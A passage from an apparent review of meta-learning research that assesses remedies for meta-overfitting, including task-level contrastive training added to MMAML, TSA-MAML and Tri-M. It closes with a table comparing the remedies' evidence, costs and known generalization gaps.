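where sim is cosine similarity, τ is a constant and k runs over all the other task versions in the batch. The loss is low when the two versions lie close together and other tasks lie further away. In a batch of two tasks with τ = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 to its twin and 0.1 to each version of the other task gives a loss of 0.34. If all three similarities were equal, it would be 1.10.

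The training made tasks from different datasets easier to separate. A linear classifier could identify a task's dataset from z 99.1% of the time, up from 86.6%. The loss was also added to MMAML, which adjusts MAML's starting weights to suit each task, and to TSA-MAML, which keeps a separate starting point for each cluster of tasks. Accuracy rose less than separability, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.4 points over mixtures of three or five datasets. The largest gain, from 59.4% to 61.8%, includes a rise of nearly seven points on birds and a fall of two on Omniglot.

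On Meta-Dataset, Topollai and Choromanska added the loss to Tri-M, a stronger method that normally requires each training task to be labeled with its source dataset. Accuracy stayed at 71.4%, and on datasets absent from training it rose from 67.6% to 67.7%. They fairly count it as a success that Tri-M no longer needs those labels, but the small gain on unfamiliar data is little evidence that the method reduces meta-overfitting.

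Of the remedies in the table, only the exact Bayesian update has published errors for both training and held-out tasks. Held-out accuracy rose with rotation, mixing, pooled datasets and contrastive training, but the papers don't report the gap.

| Remedy | Form of overfitting it addresses | Best evidence | Cost | Is the gap known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations as new classes | Learner | miniImageNet, ResNet-10: 51.7% → 56.3% | Lowered a small network's accuracy on miniImageNet | No |
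| Mixing support and query examples | Learner, and possibly memorization | miniImageNet, ResNet-18: 51.8% → 54.9% | More settings to tune | No |
| Pruned copies of the network | Both | miniImageNet, ResNet-18: 51.8% → 56.2% | About three times the training time, or little extra for the light version | Narrower in plotted curves |
| Exact Bayesian update | Learner, and memorization in its classification versions | Omniglot gap of 3.8 points, compared with 13.7 for the Transformer | Features can't adapt to the stream, and it barely helps on CIFAR-100 | Yes |
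| Frozen CLIP features | Learner | CIFAR-100, Transformer: 17.2% → 62.7% | CASIA: 99.6% → 93.8%, and test classes may not be new to CLIP | Narrower by at least 45 points on CIFAR-100 |
| Many small datasets | Learner | Left-out domains, 9 → 27 datasets: 53.3% → 59.5% | Collecting and checking the datasets | No |
| Task-level contrastive training | Learner | Five datasets, MMAML: 59.4% → 61.8% | An extra loss to tune, with no gain for Tri-M | No |
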